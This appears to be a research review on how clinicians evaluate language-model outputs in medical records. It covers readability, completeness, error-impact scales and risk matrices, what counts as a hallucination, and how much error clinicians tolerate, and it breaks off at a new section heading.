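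*From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber, 2026) points out that a readability formula can score "ptosis", the medical term for a drooping eyelid, as easier than "congratulations". *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) notes that different formulas can disagree by several grade levels on the same passage. AHRQ recommends using a formula alongside its checklist but not in place of it.

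Ayadi and colleagues also show that a readability formula can rate more cautious text as harder to read. They generated 500 artificial menstrual-health records and had three models summarise each one for the patient under three prompts, producing 4,500 summaries. The average Flesch-Kincaid grade was 8.6 with a plain prompt. It rose to 10.6 when the prompt told the models to stick to the evidence and preserve uncertainty, and to 11.0 when the prompt also asked for plain-language definitions of medical terms. Across the three prompts, the share of claims that an automatic checker could not trace to the supplied information fell from 24% to 18%.

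Some of the extra difficulty is probably real, since the more careful summaries were longer and used more medical terms. But the last increase in measured difficulty came with definitions intended to help the reader, while sentence length stayed about the same. A readability formula counts the syllables in "heart rate variability" whether or not an explanation follows. Ayadi and colleagues didn't test the summaries with human readers, so they can't tell how much harder the summaries were to understand.

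*Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (Han, 2026) reports how parents of children with heart disease rated the readability of summaries written by GPT-4o mini. The model summarised notes on 50 patients in a paediatric cardiac intensive care unit, with instructions to write six to eight sentences at a sixth-to-eighth-grade level. The summaries were at grade 10.6, but the parents rated their readability at 3.36 out of 4, towards the "easy to read" end of the scale.

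The mismatch has several possible explanations. Parents of heart patients may already know many of the long words that raise the grade, and a summary of a few sentences is less tiring than a long leaflet at the same level. The parents also read about other people's children, in calmer circumstances than a parent whose child is in intensive care. They rated how easy the text felt, but nobody tested whether they had understood it correctly, which is also part of readability. Han warns that the result may not apply to people with lower health literacy.

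Readability formulas and human readers sometimes agree. When Xu and colleagues had models rewrite French discharge letters for patients, a French readability formula rated none of the models' versions easier to read than the originals. Two clinicians were also dissatisfied with the versions' readability, and more so with their tone.

In Han's study, two parents and two cardiologists reviewed each summary alongside the original note, and the parents rated the summaries as more helpful. Parents' average scores on three helpfulness questions ranged from 3.25 to 3.36 out of 4, while physicians gave 2.97 when asked how helpful the summary would be for a family. Physicians were guessing at families' needs, so they may have underestimated the value of a plain account of what had changed since the day before. But they were also better placed to notice missing information, and they rated completeness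 at 3.04.

### Brevity and completeness

A short summary is quicker to read but may omit something the reader needs. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital, each with one version by a physician and one by GPT-4o. Reviewers were not told which was which. The AI versions averaged 124 words and the physicians' 204. Reviewers rated the AI versions as more concise (a median of 5.0 against 4.5) but less complete (4.5 against 5.0). Correctness was similar, and the median total was 14 out of 15 for both.

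The equal totals are misleading because adding the scores lets a high score for brevity offset a low score for completeness. Twenty of the AI summaries scored 2 or less for completeness, and nine of those lacked the management plan. A family doctor needs that plan to know what to do next, however concise the summary is. When asked "Would you trust this discharge summary for routine clinical use?", both reviewers said yes for 95.5% of the physicians' summaries but 85.3% of the AI summaries.

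The physicians' summaries also varied far more in length, from 40 to 966 words, compared with 68 to 176 for the AI's. Some of the long ones were no doubt padded, but a complicated hospital stay may need 400 words, and a model that always writes about 120 will have to leave more out. Croxford and colleagues found that reviewers rated summaries lower for thoroughness and organisation when the source notes were longer.

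*Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* found that longer outputs tended to be more complete and helpful but no more faithful to the source. A word limit can therefore remove useful information without making the output more accurate. For example, cutting the five-word instruction "stop 48 hours before colonoscopy" from the synthetic note would save the reader perhaps two seconds.

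### Fields, order and links to the source

Fields can ease the trade-off, because a clinician checking for allergies can go straight to that field in a long form but would have to scan a paragraph for the same information. However, a schema can separate facts that belong together. If the apixaban dose is in a medication table and the instruction to stop it is under "procedures", both fields are correct, but a doctor who reads only the table will miss the instruction.

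Order matters for the same reason. To get full marks for Organized in PDSQI-9, a summary must arrange its statements logically both in time and by problem or body system. A summary that keeps the order of the source notes gets a 3. A chronological list suits a reader who wants to know how an illness developed, but a doctor with ten minutes before a procedure would rather see the apixaban instruction first.

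Links to the source let a reader check a doubtful statement without searching the whole record. In PDSQI-9, a summary that groups all its citations together instead of placing them beside the statements they support can score no higher than 2 on Cited. Summaries that scored well on Cited also tended to score well on Organized, Succinct and Useful. But the researchers had told some models to do several things badly at once, so this correlation doesn't show that links make a summary more useful. Showing that would require an experiment that gives readers the same summary with and without links and measures how quickly and correctly they answer questions about the patient.

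Neither PDSQI-9 nor FRAIT measures reading speed. Croxford and colleagues timed whole reviews, including time spent on the source notes, and Deschepper couldn't get reliable times because reviewers were free to take breaks.

### Direct ratings of actionability

Few studies ask clinicians to rate actionability directly, and those that do so for field extraction are especially hard to find. Ye and colleagues list actionability among the qualities that clinicians rate in medical language models, but for extraction they describe evaluation by F1, correct mapping to standard terms and coverage of key fields. Xu and colleagues likewise used precision, recall and F1 for all three of their extraction tasks and kept clinician ratings for other kinds of output.

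*DistillNote* comes closest to a direct test. Two clinicians compared summaries, some in a structured format, of 18 hospital admission notes. They saw the original note with two unlabelled summaries and chose the summary that better supported medical decisions. The sample is small, and a preference doesn't show that either summary was good enough to act on.

*Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports* had two radiology fellows rate whether each summary kept "all relevant/actionable information" from the original. That wording combines relevance and actionability in one rating. If a summary kept the recommendation for a follow-up scan but dropped a relevant but harmless finding, the rating wouldn't show which kind of information was missing.

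Most studies use a stand-in, and each has its own weakness:

- Usefulness, as in PDSQI-9, depends on the reviewer's idea of what the reader needs, and reviewers often disagree about it. Studies that use model judges to apply PDSQI-9 inherit this problem, since they compare the judges with human scores.
- Readiness for use, as in the trust question, also reflects style. Mehri and colleagues note that clinicians may recognise AI-written text and trust it less for that reason.
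- Revision needed, which Han had physicians rate, measures the work left to do. A reviewer who doesn't know about the colonoscopy might see nothing to revise in "apixaban 5 mg twice daily".

A checklist would make actionability more specific. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* divides it into seven features, including a clear action, its timing, what to monitor and when to seek help. The researchers decided which features applied to each question without looking at the chatbots' answers, so a fluent answer couldn't influence the standard. The same method could work for extractions. For apixaban before a colonoscopy, the checklist might be the drug, the dose, when to stop, when to restart and whom to call about bleeding. A reviewer would then mark each item as present, missing from the extraction or not documented in the record.

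## How do clinicians judge the impact of an error?

If a checklist counts every error equally, a missing phone number and a missing stop date for a blood thinner each lose one mark, although the missing date is far more likely to cause bleeding. Clinicians can distinguish between such errors by rating their impact. A rating combines up to three judgements: how severe the harm could be, how likely it is to occur, and whether someone would notice the error in time to prevent it.

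The three can point in different directions. Suppose an extraction of the synthetic note gives the apixaban dose as 50 mg instead of 5 mg. A patient who took that much could bleed badly. But the largest apixaban tablet is 5 mg, so a pharmacist would have to supply ten tablets for each dose and would almost certainly query it. Now suppose the extraction omits the instruction to stop the drug before the colonoscopy. The likely harm is smaller, but the output looks perfectly normal. A rough way to combine the judgements is to multiply them:

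- expected harm = severity × chance that the uncorrected error causes harm × chance that nobody corrects it

In an example with invented numbers, the overdose has a severity of 10 and the omission has a severity of 4, and either would harm half of the patients if nobody corrected it. If one overdose in 50 and one omission in four go uncorrected, the expected harm is 10 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.1 for the overdose and 4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5 for the omission, which is five times as high even though the omission is less severe.

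Rating scales differ in how they account for the chance that an error will be corrected. AHRQ's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* defines a near miss as an unsafe situation that differs from a preventable injury only in its outcome, because luck or early detection protected the patient. Scales for real incidents assign a lower rating when a patient was protected in this way. On a form from the Oregon Patient Safety Commission, staff rate the harm that remains after any attempts to limit the damage, so an overdose that the pharmacist intercepts would be rated as little or no harm. Studies of language models mostly rate potential harm, since nobody has treated a patient on the basis of the output. Potential harm is a fair basis for comparing two models, but it overstates what patients would suffer if staff catch most of the errors.

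### From two labels to a risk matrix

The simplest scale has two labels. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) calls an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. Reviewers can apply this scale quickly, but it gives the same label to an error that could lead to an unnecessary blood test and one that could lead to a fatal bleed.

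Scales with several levels separate minor errors from serious ones. The HSC Business Services Organisation's *Model matrix* (2026), from Northern Ireland's health service, rates consequences from 1, negligible (an injury that needs little or no treatment), to 5, catastrophic. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports an average harm rating of 0.57 out of 7, with only three errors scoring 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or higher. Yet 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained a hallucination, and 47% omitted something clinically relevant.

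A mean harm score per error is a poor summary of safety because extra harmless errors lower it. If GPT-4 had also misspelled a word in every summary, the mean would have fallen without making any patient safer. Counting the errors per hundred summaries that reach a chosen level of harm avoids this problem.

Hospitals already use risk matrices, which combine consequence with likelihood, for hazards of all kinds. The Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Risk rating Score Guide Matrix* (2023) multiplies the two scores, so a consequence of 3 and a likelihood of 3 give a rating of 9. A safety report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard* uses a lookup table instead:

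| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Scores of 4 and 5 are unacceptable, and the organisation has to eliminate or control the risk. A 3 is acceptable only when further reduction is impractical, a 2 is tolerable if reducing the risk would cost more than the improvement is worth, and a 1 needs no action.

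The consequence level depends partly on how many patients the hazard affects. One death is rated major, and several are rated catastrophic. A matrix therefore suits failures that may recur, while a major or minor label describes a single error. If one extraction drops the instruction to stop apixaban and the patient has a severe bleed but should recover soon, the consequence is "considerable". If the software routinely drops such instructions and several patients bleed, it is "major". A reviewer who sees one patient's extraction at a time cannot tell which applies.

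Raters also have to decide which outcome to rate. Most patients who arrive for a colonoscopy still taking apixaban would probably face nothing worse than a postponed appointment, which is "minor". A few could bleed severely, and one might die. At low likelihood, the matrix gives 1 for the postponement, 2 for the bleed and 3 for the death. Two clinicians who agree on every fact can therefore score the same omission differently unless the instructions specify whether to rate the usual outcome or the worst plausible one.

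### Head and neck cancer records

Van Koevorden and colleagues had clinicians rate the impact of errors in field extraction. Two physicians and an open-source language model extracted data in 29 categories from the records of 60 patients seen in head and neck oncology. The records totaled 1,482 pages, about 25 per patient.

Six clinical experts evaluated 2,555 extracted values. In a blinded first step, they decided whether the model's value matched the physicians' consensus. They then sorted each mismatch into one of five types: incorrect, incomplete, missing, hallucination or overcomplete (too much information). The study calculated accuracy, precision, recall and F1 from the experts' labels rather than from a count of shared words. It also scored the impact of errors on a five-point scale.

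Accuracy ranged from 74% for pathology (95% confidence interval 65% to 82%) to 90% for patient characteristics (87% to 94%). The experts rated 68 of the 2,555 values (2.7%) as high-impact errors. That is more than one per patient on average, although some records may have had several and others none. The accuracies imply that between 10% and 26% of all values were wrong, so between about one in ten and one in four errors were high-impact, a share that a hospital could not have worked out from the accuracy figures alone.

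About four of the values (0.16%) were hallucinations, and the experts rated their impact as low. The high-impact errors must therefore have been of the other types, and a hospital that tested this model only for hallucinations would have missed them.

The figure of 68 is uncertain because the evaluators' impact ratings varied widely. A different panel might have counted 40 or 100.

The two physicians also disagreed with each other on 29% of values (25% to 33%), while the model differed from the consensus on 10% to 26%. These figures do not show that the model did better than the physicians, because when two physicians disagree, one of them may be right. If exactly one physician was wrong at each disagreement and neither was wrong when they agreed, their average error rate was half of 29%, or 14.5%, which is well inside the model's range.

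People can also disagree about extraction far less than 29% of the time. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate Data Extraction From Surgical Pathology Reports*, two reviewers gave the same answer to 999 of 1,008 questions about thyroid cancer reports, while the language model agreed with each of them on about 89%. The reviewers answered 12 questions about each report, typically in two minutes or less. The physicians in the head and neck study had to find 29 categories of information in about 25 pages, where notes from different dates may well conflict.

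Some apparent model errors are mistakes in the reference standard. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a radiation oncology study, reviewers rechecked routinely entered data and disagreed with about 7.5% of the test values. A reviewer should therefore check the source record before rating the impact of a mismatch, because a serious data-entry error may otherwise be counted as the model's.

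Van Koevorden and colleagues also found that the model cut the average extraction time from 8.6 to 1.9 minutes per case. They consider its accuracy acceptable with human oversight. A reviewer could easily need more than the 6.7 minutes saved to find one high-impact error in 25 pages, so the benefit depends on how much reviewers have to check.

### CREOLA

Asgari and colleagues, who all worked for Tortus AI, studied drafted visit notes. The first prompts they tested came from the company's own product. They built a review platform called CREOLA (Clinical Review of LLMs and AI) and ran 18 experiments on it, producing 450 notes. Each experiment used 25 consultation transcripts, mostly from mock primary care appointments, and changed the prompt or the workflow so that the team could see which changes reduced errors.

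Fifty doctors passed a questionnaire on the method and were then paid £5 per note to take part in the review. Two of them checked each note. They compared every sentence in the note with the transcript to find hallucinations, and every sentence in the transcript with the note to find clinically relevant omissions. They labelled each error major or minor, and a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled disagreements.

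| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Errors rated major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues found that a larger share of hallucinations than omissions were major, and they conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That is true of a single error picked at random, but omissions were so much more common that the notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. This difference is hard to see in the headline rates because the hallucination rate is a share of note sentences and the omission rate is a share of transcript sentences, which were nearly four times as numerous.

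The rates describe a 2023 version of GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. They also combine results from good and bad set-ups. In one experiment, the model broke the transcript into a list of facts before writing the note. It produced 54 hallucinations, 28% of all those in the study, and 25 of them were major. With a simpler workflow and a structured prompt, the model had produced nine, of which four were major. The extra extraction step led to more hallucinations here, although one might expect it to keep a model closer to the facts.

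The two best set-ups did far better than the average. In 25 notes, one made one major hallucination and ten major omissions, and the other made two major hallucinations and no major omissions. Asgari and colleagues compare these results favourably with an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per note written by a person. But that study also counted minor errors. With minor omissions included, the first set-up made 84 omissions, or 3.4 per note, which is only slightly fewer than the four in the earlier study. The team had also refined its prompts on the same transcripts, so the error rates on new consultations would probably be higher. When the team's own clinicians wrote notes from the transcripts, they made slightly more hallucinations than the model but fewer omissions.

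The safety assessment starts from these labels and adds likelihood, following methods that manufacturers use for medical devices:

1. The team works out how often a type of error occurs in the 25 notes of an experiment. Below 1% is "very low", up to 10% is "low", 10% to 60% is "medium", up to 90% is "high", and anything above that is "very high".
2. Clinicians choose the consequence from a table that runs from minor to catastrophic, with almost the same wording as the NHS one.
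3. A matrix combines the two into a risk score.

Twenty-five notes are too few for the lower end of this scale. One affected note is 4% of the sample, so an error can count as "very low" only if it never appears. Even an error that affects 11% of notes, enough for "medium", would be absent from a sample of 25 about 5% of the time (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that an error affects fewer than 1% of notes, a team would need about 300 notes with no cases.

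An error with a "very low" likelihood can still affect many patients. If it occurs in 0.5% of notes, a hospital that produces 100,000 notes a year would have 500 with the error. If one such error could kill one patient, it scores 2 on the NHS matrix, which is tolerable when prevention costs too much, while a near-certain inconvenience scores 3. That ranking may be sensible for one patient's note, but a safety team also has to consider how many notes the software will write.

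### A weighted score

To compare two systems, a team can give each level of impact a weight and add up the results:

- weighted harm = (errors at level 1 × weight of level 1) + (errors at level 2 × weight of level 2) + …

Suppose two systems each fill in 100 fields. System A makes eight trivial errors, such as misspelling "anaphylaxis", and system B makes two severe ones, such as reporting an embolism that the scan excluded. For illustration, each trivial error has a weight of 1 and each severe error a weight of 25.

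| | Trivial errors (weight 1) | Severe errors (weight 25) | Accuracy | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 8 | 0 | 92% | 8 |
| System B | 0 | 2 | 98% | 50 |

System B is more accurate, but its weighted harm is more than six times as high. The systems tie at a weight of 4, when two severe errors equal eight trivial ones. To agree that System B does more harm, clinicians only have to agree that a false embolism is more than four times as bad as a spelling mistake, not whether it is 25 or 100 times as bad.

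But a weighted sum allows unacceptable trade-offs. At these weights, 50 trivial errors count the same as two severe ones, yet a form with half its fields misspelled would be unusable for other reasons. A system could also offset a new severe error by fixing 25 spelling mistakes. A separate limit on severe errors prevents this, much as the NHS matrix classifies some risks as unacceptable however well the system performs otherwise.

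### Are impact ratings too subjective to use?

An obvious objection to these judgments is that they depend on opinion. Van Koevorden and colleagues' six experts differed widely, and people who rate harm professionally also struggle to agree. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* tested two versions of a standard American scale on nine descriptions of safety incidents. In three of the nine, fewer than 60% of respondents chose the same score. Kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.51 for the older version and 0.47 for the newer one. Rating an extraction error is presumably harder, because the rater has to imagine what would happen to the patient, whereas these respondents were told what had happened.

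Written rubrics are the usual remedy, but in the same study a revised scale improved agreement on some incidents and reduced it on others. Respondents confused "injury limited to additional treatment" with "temporary harm" on the older version, and had trouble telling moderate harm from the levels on either side on the newer one. A rubric probably works better when it refers to something a reviewer can check. Two doctors with the record in front of them can discuss "Could this change the diagnosis or management?" more easily than "Is this harm moderate?", because the first question is about what a doctor would do next. Worked examples from the hospital's own records, with the agreed score and the reason for it, would help further.

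The choice of raters also matters. On the newer AHRQ scale, kappa rose to 0.58 among the more experienced respondents, which is still moderate. Professional background can also affect what a reviewer regards as an error. In *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*, a radiation oncologist, a medical physicist and a language model all gave the same answer in 78.8% of cases. In six cases the model agreed only with the oncologist, who reported using clinical expertise to interpret ambiguous notes, and in one case it agreed only with the physicist. The raters should include someone from the profession that acts on the data field being reviewed.

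Using several raters reduces the influence of any one of them, but only if the team keeps their separate scores. Suppose three clinicians rate one error 1, 1 and 5 on a five-point scale, and another 2, 2 and 3. Both average 2.3. The clinicians roughly agree that the second error is mild. With the first, either the third clinician misread it or the other two missed a danger, perhaps because only the third knows that the patient has a colonoscopy next week. The team should find out which before recording the score.

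The separate scores also show whether disagreement between reviewers affects the decision. In the example of systems A and B, if a reviewer rated one of B's two severe errors as trivial, B's weighted harm would fall from 50 to 26, still well above A's 8. If another reviewer rated one of A's trivial errors as severe, A's weighted harm would rise to 32, still below B's 50. Only a reviewer who made both changes would prefer B, by 26 to 32. A hospital that saw all these results could choose A with some confidence despite the disagreement. If the order had changed with every reviewer, the separate scores would have shown that the ratings could not settle the choice, while a single average would have hidden this.

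## How much unsupported content will clinicians tolerate?

Clinicians have to agree that a statement is a hallucination before they can rate its impact. This can be difficult because doctors routinely write down things that nobody said. When a patient complains of pain "after I eat", the doctor writes "postprandial pain". A burning pain that rises into the chest may become "reflux" in the notes. Few doctors would call either term made up, even if nobody used it in the conversation.

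An extraction of the synthetic note about the patient on apixaban could depart from its wording in several ways:

| Departure | Example | Supported by the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into another term | "takes an anticoagulant" | yes |
| Inference that follows from the facts | "avoid amoxicillin" (a type of penicillin) | yes |
| Plausible guess | "apixaban for atrial fibrillation" | no |
| Unwarranted precision | "last apixaban dose on Monday at 8 a.m." | no |
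| Wrong value | "apixaban 50 mg" | no |
| Invented fact | "allergic to aspirin" | no |

Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, is a common reason for taking apixaban, so that guess would often be right. But the note gives no reason, and this patient might be taking it because of an earlier clot. A reviewer caught a similar guess in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records. The AI summary attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to "worsening control". The doctor had actually raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether control was worse.

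### Literal and clinical definitions

Augnito Research (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, sorts the claims in a drafted visit note into five tiers:

1. Direct statement: the patient reports a headache, and the note lists a headache.
2. Paraphrase, including a generic drug name in place of a brand name.
3. Inference: burning stomach pain and antacid use become "likely" peptic ulcer disease.
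4. Overreach: the claim has no basis in the conversation.
5. Contradiction: the patient denies drinking alcohol, and the note describes a problem as alcohol-related.

Claims in tiers 1 to 3 count as supported, and those in tiers 4 and 5 count as hallucinations.

The researchers used a language model to write notes from 100 anonymised consultations and a model judge to check each claim. When they told the judge to flag anything that nobody had stated outright, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. Human annotators put it at 10.4%. The judge's rate fell to 9.1% when the researchers told it to accept paraphrases and reasonable inferences, gave it entries from standard medical terminologies, and had it look for support anywhere in the conversation. The judge still had to flag any drug, dose, frequency or duration with no equivalent in the conversation, along with unsupported diagnoses, procedures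 that nobody mentioned and contradictions.

The notes were the same throughout, so the fall from 35.2% to 9.1% came entirely from how the judge assessed them. A hospital comparing two products' hallucination rates therefore needs to know how each vendor treats inference. Similar averages don't show that the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims, since two reviewers could each flag ten claims in a hundred and have none in common. Augnito sells medical documentation software, so it has a commercial interest in a definition that lowers the error rate of such products.

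The paper's sample consultation shows how hard the boundary is to apply. The patient "smoked for about fifteen years", which became a "15 pack-year history" in the note. A pack-year means a pack of cigarettes a day for a year, but nobody had asked how much the patient smoked. The total would be 7.5 pack-years at half a pack a day and 30 at two packs. Doctors use this number to help decide who should have lung cancer screening.

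The more lenient judge also accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, although the conversation contains no vital signs. Such phrases can be harmful. *Beyond human ears*, a review of AI scribes (software that drafts visit notes), reports that scribes have documented examinations that never took place.

Another accepted claim was a plan to consider referring the patient to a specialist if symptoms persisted. The doctor had not mentioned this, but guidelines recommend it. It may be a useful suggestion in a draft that the doctor will read and sign, but it is false in an extraction meant to record what the doctor planned. Accepting tier 3 therefore makes more sense for drafted notes than for field extraction, where a schema can keep inferences in a separate field or exclude them.

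Some doctors object to inferences even in drafts. One doctor who tried a scribe in the study *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* complained that it "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". Another, interviewed for *Can the Administrative Loads of Physicians be Alleviated by AI-Facilitated Clinical Documentation?*, found that a scribe added "random" diagnoses unrelated to anything discussed.

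Clinicians also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026), two radiologists checked summaries of 105 reports for hallucinations and agreed with an F1 of only 0.46. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), seven medically trained annotators classified errors in models' answers about 20 published cases. Their agreement on the type of hallucination averaged 0.27 on an index where 1 means identical labels. In one timeline of a patient's illness, one annotator objected to a missing stomach operation, another to the timing of two earlier visits, and a third to findings listed under the wrong visit. The missing operation is an omission, but the annotator had to record it as a type of hallucination.

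### A limit for each field and use

To set a limit, a hospital has to express tolerance as a rate for a particular field and use. If it can estimate how often unsupported content would hurt someone, it can calculate that rate:

- acceptable rate = acceptable injuries per extraction ÷ injuries per unsupported value

A single hallucination rate for the whole form can't show whether each field is within its own limit, and those limits can differ widely. Suppose a hospital will accept one injury per 10,000 extractions from each field. If one in ten invented doses would injure a patient, the hospital can accept an invented dose in 0.1% of extractions. If only one in 1,000 invented entries about a patient's former job would injure a patient, the limit for that field is 10%, a hundred times higher. These numbers are made up, and doctors would probably lose patience with the job field well before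 10%.

The limit for invented allergies should also be low, even though adding one may seem like a safe mistake. A patient wrongly recorded as allergic to penicillin may get second-choice antibiotics for years, because staff copy allergies from one record to the next and seldom have a reason to delete them.

For any field, the limit on unsupported content can be higher if a doctor will check the value against the source than if other software will act on it directly.

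### From sentences to notes

A hallucination rate also needs a unit. The CREOLA study of drafted visit notes found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, which sounds rare. But if each sentence has an independent 1.47% chance of being hallucinated, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one is:

- 1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

A doctor who sees 26 patients a day would get about nine such notes.

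Hallucinations may cluster in some notes, since a confusing conversation could produce several. An average of 0.44 per note could mean that 44% of notes have one each, or that about 15% have three each. A hospital should therefore count the notes that contain hallucinations directly if it can.

Published hallucination rates can look further apart than they are when some count summaries and others count sentences. In the study of emergency department summaries, 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained a hallucination. That is nearly 30 times CREOLA's rate of 1.47%, but CREOLA's rate is per sentence and would imply hallucinations in 36% of notes.

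To keep 95% of 30-sentence notes free of hallucinations, a model would need a hallucination rate of about 0.17% per sentence. Short forms are less likely to contain one. At a rate of 1.47% per field, about 10% of seven-field forms would contain a hallucination.

### Choosing a limit in advance

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a way to enforce a limit per document. CARE leaves a model's summary unchanged but flags the sentences that a clinician should check:

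1. The hospital collects source records and their summaries, from the same kinds of cases as those it will process later. These are the calibration data.
2. A strong language model, GPT-5 in this study, labels each summary sentence as supported or unsupported. Clinicians could do this instead.
3. A cheaper model grades each sentence five times, giving 1 for supported, 0.5 for partly supported and 0 for unsupported. The average is the sentence's support score.
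4. The hospital chooses a limit, α, which is the largest acceptable share of documents with an unflagged hallucination. The main experiments used 0.15.
5. A program finds the lowest cutoff score that keeps the calibration documents within the limit.
6. For new summaries, CARE flags every sentence that scores at or below the cutoff.

Step 5 includes a small correction for the size of the sample:

- (calibration documents with an unflagged hallucination + 1) ÷ (calibration documents + 1) ≤ α

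For example, the researchers had 86 calibration documents from ACI-Bench, a set of doctor-patient conversations. At most 12 could contain an unflagged hallucination, because 13/87 is just under 0.15 and 14/87 is above it. Stricter limits need more data. A limit of 1%, which might suit medication doses, requires at least 99 calibration documents, and with exactly 99, none may contain an unflagged hallucination.

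If new documents resemble the calibration data, CARE guarantees that, on average, no more than 15% of them will contain an unflagged hallucination. The guarantee doesn't cover any particular patient or group of patients. It also doesn't limit the total number of hallucinations, because a summary full of them meets the requirement as long as CARE flags every one. It depends, too, on what the labelling model classified as a hallucination.

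In tests on five kinds of documents, CARE flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the hallucinations that GPT-5 had labelled. Between 5.7% and 12.8% of documents had at least one hallucination that CARE did not flag. Meeting the same limit by rejecting whole summaries would have required discarding 28% to 84% of them.

Bedi and colleagues describe 0.15 as a moderate target for their experiments, not a clinical recommendation. They suggest a lower limit where missed content is harmful, as in discharge medication plans, and a higher one where a later reader still checks the source. CARE can enforce a limit, but clinicians have to choose it.

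### Two clinicians check CARE

Two clinicians independently labelled 46 of the documents. They identified 83 hallucinated sentences, counting a sentence twice if both marked it, and CARE had flagged 73 of them (88%). Unflagged hallucinations remained in 11% of documents by one clinician's labels and 9% by the other's.

The result was worse on the 15 documents from ACI-Bench, where the figures were 20% and 27%, above the 15% limit. These percentages represent only three and four documents, so the result may be due to chance. But GPT-5 was also more lenient than the clinicians on this dataset, flagging only about half of the sentences they considered hallucinated. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model judge will err on the side of caution, even though Augnito's literal judge was much stricter than its human annotators.

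CARE controls omissions separately. It flags source sentences that seem important and are missing from the summary, and it limits the average share of omissions that go unflagged, again to 15%. On ACI-Bench, the share was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, so the same flags met the limit for only one of them. The clinicians had marked 27 and 31 omissions but agreed on only 21. On summaries of hospital stays, where they agreed more often, the shares were 9.9% and 9.7%. These estimates are all imprecise because each dataset had only 15 or 16 labelled documents.

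The researchers also had three clinicians complete 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE's flags. Reviews took about 11 minutes with or without the flags. Clinicians themselves found 50.4% of the omissions without the flags and 60.3% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. When the flags were shown, clinicians and CARE together found 79.0%. Clinicians edited flagged and unflagged hallucinated sentences at similar rates. If that holds in practice, limiting unflagged hallucinations won't ensure that the final summary contains few hallucinations.

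### Stated tolerance and actual use

There is little direct evidence on how much unsupported content clinicians would accept. The clearest figures come from an informal poll about X-rays, not text. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, polled staff in a Copenhagen radiology department after a new AI tool had misread its first patient's knee X-ray. The 44 people in the analysis, who could include secretaries as well as radiologists, would accept errors in 6.8% of readings by AI and 11.3% by humans.

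The answers varied widely, and the researchers excluded one person who would have accepted error rates of 80% from AI and 30% from humans. Including that person would narrow the gap between the limits, to 8.4% for AI and 11.7% for humans. In earlier research, the tool's error rate was 13% and human readers' was 10% to 14%, so neither would have met the 6.8% limit set for AI.

Kim and colleagues surveyed 75 professionals about hallucinations, and 70 completed the questionnaire. They describe it as a clinician survey, but only 23 of the 75 were physicians. None of the 31 questions was about what rate of hallucinations would be acceptable. The closest was about how much hallucinations affected respondents' work. Of the 59 who answered it, 31 reported little or no impact and seven reported a high or very high impact. Most were probably not thinking of medical records, since respondents mentioned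 hallucinations in literature reviews 38 times and in record summaries four times.

Clinicians' behaviour suggests that they tolerate many errors in drafts. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 141 British family doctors who used AI scribes. Thirty-two per cent found errors often or always, and 14% considered the errors significant to critical. Yet 55% rated the notes as better than standard documentation, and 80% spent less time on paperwork. The survey asked only current users about errors, so it missed doctors who had stopped using scribes because of errors.

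Clinicians can also use a tool without accepting its mistakes. In the same survey, 57% of users corrected errors often or almost always. Clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* considered a scribe safe as long as they examined every note before submitting it. Some staff in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* found the errors acceptable but insisted on continuous review. Clinicians can even use AI while distrusting it. In a survey of 519 clinicians by the medical app company epocrates, about seven in ten used AI at work, and 89% of those users cited lack of trust as a problem.

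These doctors expected to correct the drafts, so their tolerance for errors is weak evidence of what they would accept in a finished record. Extracted fields may not get that check, because a program can copy thousands of values into a database without anyone reading them. A more useful survey would specify the field, the unit being counted and the amount of checking. For example, researchers could ask doctors how many of 100 medication lists could contain an invented dose before they would stop using the tool, then repeat the question for lists that nobody will check.

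## Why do omissions matter, and what is lost with a negative finding?

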